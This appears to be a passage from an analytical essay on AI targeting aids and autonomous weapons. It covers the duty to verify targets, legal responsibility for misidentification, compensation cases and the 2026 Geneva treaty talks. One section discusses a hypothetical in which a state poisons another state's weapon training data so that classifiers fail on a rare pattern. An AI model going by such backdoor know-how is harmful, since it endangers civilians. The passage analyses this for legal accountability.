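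When an AI system that alerts crews to civilians raises a false alarm, the crew usually loses some time, whereas a classifier that wrongly reports a target may get somebody killed. Designers can therefore make the alert very sensitive and accept many false alarms, up to the point where crews start to ignore the alerts.

Software that fails to give a warning is more dangerous if people have come to depend on it. Suppose a crew notices 90 per cent of the civilians who enter an area, and the software independently detects 80 per cent. Together they miss 2 per cent. But if the crew relaxes and notices only half, together they miss 10 per cent, as many as the crew missed alone. The staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence at Minab may have relied in the same way on a warning that didn't yet exist.

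The best evidence in the CNA report is that civilian harm in Afghanistan fell by 20 per cent within a year once analysts had identified common causes and commanders had changed their procedures. This suggests that many such incidents are preventable, but it is not evidence that software would prevent them. Lewis and Ilachinski also work through one incident in Afghanistan and conclude that several of their proposed tools might have helped, but they already knew what had gone wrong, which makes it easier to think of a tool that would have caught it.

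In Somalia, by contrast, recorded civilian deaths per strike rose by roughly a third after Maven arrived, from about 0.39 to 0.52. Airwars recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter. The looser rules of the same period could explain the rise, and a few very deadly strikes can change such an average a great deal.

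The record in Somalia doesn't directly test CNA's proposals, however. The military brought Maven there to find people and vehicles faster, while Lewis and Ilachinski want software that alerts crews to reasons not to strike, and they say they don't see armed forces acquiring systems for that purpose. Researchers could test the idea without endangering anyone by having crews review recordings of past strikes, some with the alerts and some without. They would need to count the civilians each group noticed, the real targets it chose not to strike and the mistakes it made when no alert appeared.

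## Rules on verifying targets and answering for mistakes

The law of armed conflict obliges armed forces to check their targets. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, everyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is not. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify is also part of customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

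The group that sent its patrol craft after whalers is not at war, so ordinary criminal and civil law would apply to it. If a navy at war used the same craft to stop enemy supply ships, its officers would have to do whatever is practicable to make sure that the craft did not fire on a freighter full of passengers. They may weigh military considerations, such as the danger of sending an aircraft for a closer look. The protocol's drafters rejected an absolute duty to "ensure" that targets are military as unrealistic, so the law does not require officers to identify every target correctly.

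The protocol also requires attackers, in cases of doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian and that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not serving the enemy's military effort. States disagree about how much doubt triggers this presumption. According to Sari, the Red Cross commentary on the protocol calls for more information even if the doubt is slight, whereas the British manual applies the presumption only when the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not a lawful one. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation.

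A classifier whose flags are right 16 per cent of the time would fail the Norwegian test. Sari favours a sliding standard, in which the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would do. This closely resembles the rule for deciding when a flag is good enough to act on, and it has the same weakness, because the attacker decides how much weight to give the advantage and the harm. It could also permit attacks that Norway's test forbids. In the earlier air-defence example, firing was worthwhile at a probability of 9 per cent, even though the target was probably harmless.

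### Verifying a category or an object

An officer who fires a missile at a chosen ship can verify that ship first. Lawyers disagree about what an officer must verify before switching on an autonomous weapon. Sari's argument on this question has six steps.

1. The duty concerns the particular person or object that the weapon will attack. Enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that doesn't show that the object on the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry.
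2. Verification has four parts. Attackers gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they checked.
3. The duty lasts until the attack. A headquarters stops being a military objective when the staff move elsewhere, even if it is still on an approved list.
4. The user of an autonomous weapon gives it a category, and the weapon looks for members of that category. When the user activates it, there is no particular object to check.
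5. The user therefore cannot complete the verification beforehand. Either the machine does the rest or it returns the decision to a person.
6. Article 57 places the duty on those who plan or decide on attacks, but does not forbid them to use machines to carry it out.

Sari concludes that a machine may perform all four parts, provided it is accurate enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. If people could feasibly do the checking with more confidence, they must do it, other things being equal.

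The Red Cross holds that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, the Red Cross treats activation as the start of the attack and expects the user to ensure beforehand that whatever the weapon strikes will be a military objective when it is hit. Sari replies that this position contradicts itself, because if people must make every legal assessment and one assessment is possible only after activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the Red Cross does not.

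That reply is less decisive than it looks. Suppose the navy has sealed off a bay, inspected every ship in it, and found that all those matching the target profile are enemy supply ships. The navy would then have nothing left to verify when the craft picks one. Sari could answer that the navy has chosen a specific group of targets, so the craft no longer counts as an autonomous weapon under the draft definition in the Geneva talks. That may be right, but the disagreement would then be about what to call the craft. It would not affect the practical rule, which is to use the weapon only where someone has checked everything that could set it off.

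The word "feasible" causes another difficulty for Sari. If Article 57 requires only effort, a user who has done everything possible before activation and cannot contact the weapon afterwards has arguably met the duty, even though nobody has looked at the object. The best answer is probably that the user could have chosen a weapon that can contact them after activation.

The sixth step of Sari's argument relies partly on the French text of the protocol, whose wording for "those who plan or decide" isn't limited to natural persons. This is weak evidence, because the drafters in the 1970s were very unlikely to have had software in mind. The argument doesn't need it, since officers already use radar and identification friend or foe (IFF) systems to verify targets, and nobody considers that unlawful.

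Weapons differ in how much the machine has to verify. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives on a match. It aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Sari thinks this delegates a modest task to the machine, because the signal the Harpy detects is also what makes the object a target. But a signal may identify a radar's type but not its owner. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed air-defence systems, so a match in that war could be a radar on the attacker's own side.

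Sari's other example is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition. He imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and artillery, ranks what it finds and divides its attacks among them. It would identify these objects by visual features learned from training data. Sari acknowledges that its reliability would depend on how well those features correspond to the legal category. A classifier can learn the wrong features, as did the one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

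A commander can thus settle in advance whether a category of object is a lawful target, but a person or a machine still has to check each object. Sari is persuasive on that point. Whether a machine's check is good enough depends on its error rate where it is operating.

The rule against excessive harm to civilians has the same timing problem, and Sari sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the judgement itself, which he thinks is beyond current systems. Or its designers can make it break off the attack whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians. This last option would make the weapon much less useful to an army but is the most likely to protect bystanders.

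### When an honest mistake excuses

An attack on the wrong target isn't automatically unlawful. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, appeal judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. The belief must be both honest and reasonable, so an officer who sincerely trusts an old record but skips a quick and practicable check of it fails the test. If commanders bypassed warnings before the Minab strike that their target data were out of date, they can hardly claim that they did not know.

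Criminal law is more lenient towards individuals. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if the accused lacked the required intent because of it. Someone who fires on an airliner believing it is a fighter jet does not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief was careless. The state may still have broken its duty to verify the target and may owe compensation.

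The law is less settled when a state fires in self-defence because it wrongly believes it is under attack. On one reading of the UN Charter, the right of self-defence exists only if there really was an attack, so every such mistake is a violation. After its cruiser shot down Iran Air 655, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake about the facts, and several other governments seemed to agree. A few scholars have proposed strict liability (responsibility without proof of fault) for serious violations of the law of armed conflict, but states have not adopted it.

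A machine has no honest beliefs, so a court would have to examine the people who tested it and switched it on. If they knew its error rate, they would find it harder to plead an honest mistake. Suppose the navy sends its craft among 998 harmless ships, knowing that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of such ships and fires at every ship it flags. The officers can expect from their own tests that it will disable about ten of them, even though they don't know which ones.

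### The cruise ship and the poisoned data

In one scenario from the legal literature, more parties share the responsibility. State A keeps armed underwater vehicles at sea to return fire if it comes under attack. State B corrupts the data A uses to train them, knowing that they may then fire at harmless objects. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers, registered in neighbouring State C, for a warship about to attack. They launch missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre in C.

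State A's responsibility depends largely on what it did before the attack. If B corrupted the data before A tested the vehicles, A probably should have secured the data better. Tests with passenger ships might have revealed the fault, but they might also have missed it, because a saboteur can train a classifier to fail only on one rare pattern. If B broke in after the tests despite reasonable security, A has a better defence and could plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to comply with the law. The plea fails if A contributed to the situation or accepted the risk, and sabotage of training data is a familiar risk. A should have to prove that it was careful, since only A has the test records.

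Responsibility is easier to establish for State B if it could foresee that the vehicles would fire at other countries, even if it did not choose the cruise ship as a target. If it could not foresee any firing, it may have done no more than interfere unlawfully in A's affairs. A's poor security would not excuse B, because two states can both be responsible for the same deaths.

The families could also try to sue the developer, but American law makes that difficult when the harm arises from combat. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed a suit that relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 had brought against the government and the companies that helped build the Aegis combat system. The court never examined the relatives' claim that the system was defective.

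A commander who activated the vehicles in good faith would probably have committed no crime. Commanders can be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a machine cannot commit a crime, so this rule doesn't apply. The commander's legal position would change if the vehicles had already fired at something harmless and the commander had left them armed.

Quite possibly, then, nobody would pay the passengers' families. A could show that it had been careful, B could deny involvement, and the developer and the commander could rely on the defences above. Making the state that deploys the weapon strictly liable would fill this gap without treating its officers as criminals. States accepted such a rule in a 1972 convention, which requires a state that launches a space object to pay for damage the object causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault.

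### What victims and their families obtained

| Case | Payments and awards | Criminal penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | $61.8 million from the United States for 248 Iranian victims | None |
| Flight 752 | Iranian offer of $150,000 per victim; Canadian award of C$107 million to relatives of six victims | Prison sentences in Iran for ten members of the armed forces |
| Tempe crash | A settlement with Uber for an undisclosed sum | Three years' probation for the operator |

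Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989 over Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, almost eight years after the deaths. The United States paid $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others, without accepting legal liability. The settlement ended the case before judgment, so the court never decided whether the crew's mistake excused the attack.

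Relatives of people killed on Flight 752 sued Iran in Ontario. Canadian law generally protects foreign states from such suits, but makes an exception for terrorism by states that the government has listed as supporters of terrorism. In 2021 a judge found that the shooting had probably been intentional and an act of terrorism, and awarded them C$107 million plus interest. Iran took no part in the case. Canada's own forensic team, however, found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack. The court could hear the case only if the families proved terrorism, so they would have received nothing if the judge had found that the operator misidentified the aircraft. It is also difficult to collect the money from Iran.

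In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the missile unit to at least ten years in prison and nine others to shorter terms. The main association of victims' families rejected the trial as a sham. The same year Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought a case against Iran at the International Court of Justice. Another Ontario court ruled in 2024 that Ukraine International Airlines could not limit what it owed the families, because the airline had not proved that it was free of negligence in letting the flight leave.

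Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the Tempe crash. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company in 2019. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was the only person to receive a criminal penalty, although investigators had also criticised Uber's safety management.

Families of people killed by mistake in war usually get far less. After attacking a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, the US military paid about $6,000 for each death and disciplined 16 people without bringing criminal charges. The family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in Iraq in 2024, received a letter of condolence. The differences depend much more on whether the families had a government willing to sue or a court willing to hear them than on the kind of mistake.

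### Procedural rules before and after a strike

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, applies before anyone fires. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, end the attack or request instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. The president ordered an update in June 2026, but a published version is hard to find.

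The directive has large exceptions. Senior officials do not have to review supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. This probably covers many uses of Patriot batteries. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, which are not weapons. It also gives victims no right to compensation.

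Civilian-harm reviews let specialists examine a proposed target regardless of how planners found it, but the rules did not require one at Minab. Reviews after a strike are weaker when the force that fired decides which reports to believe, which may help explain why US Africa Command's casualty count for Somalia is so far below Airwars' estimate.

The United States requires reports of driverless-car crashes. A similar rule for armed forces would require a report each time an automated weapon attacked something outside its intended category, even if it missed. The second missile from the cruiser Gettysburg killed nobody, but it revealed the same faults as the first. A state could keep sensitive details secret and still publish the number of reports and the kinds of error involved.

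Civil aviation has the strongest rule on publishing inquiries. Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the state where an airliner crashes must investigate and publish its final report, within a year if possible. The airline's home country and the aircraft's manufacturer can send representatives to take part. The duty to publish helps explain why Iran released a report on Flight 752. But these inquiries are meant to prevent accidents, not assign blame, and the investigators could not make the Revolutionary Guards explain themselves. No comparable rule covers a missile strike on a school, so the Pentagon can withhold its report on Minab unless Congress requires its release.

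### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most that year to prevent negotiations on binding rules, while 40 countries had called for new law. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support.

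In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature. These limits fit the evidence on misidentification fairly well, because they rule out the targets that are hardest to identify, namely objects that are military only by use, and people. The ICRC (2026) also warns that police forces could adopt weapons designed to target people, although human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary.

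The United States and Russia hold that existing law is sufficient. This is a reasonable starting point, because the duties to verify targets and avoid excessive harm already apply to these weapons. A broad treaty might also forbid air defences that states have used lawfully for decades, a risk some delegations raised in the talks. A ban would also do harm if it prevented the use of a weapon that identified targets better than the soldiers it replaced, although nobody has yet published data showing that any weapon does so.

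However, existing law doesn't specify how accurate a machine must be or which checks a person must make, and governments can withdraw their own policies at will, as the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm teams showed. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) adds that these weapons could make it harder to hold anyone accountable, which is plausible given the many defences available in the cruise-ship scenario. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prevented most of the deaths that inquiries have documented, because people decided to fire on both airliners and approved the target at Minab.

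Which weapons the rules cover also depends on the definition. The draft of June 2026 describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. Sari reports a worry that an army could escape the rules by having someone approve each target the machine proposes. It might be enough for an officer to spend 20 seconds on each name. Sari would count the whole process of finding and choosing a target as selection, which would make it harder to escape the rules with a token approval.

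The experts drafting the text adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report set out elements for an agreement but left open whether that agreement should be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting the negotiations there, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

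The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so participants settled on "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reports. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

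The decision at least commits Russia and the United States to work on a text. Consensus is still required, so either country could refuse to make that text binding in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could then negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That could be faster, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined either ban.
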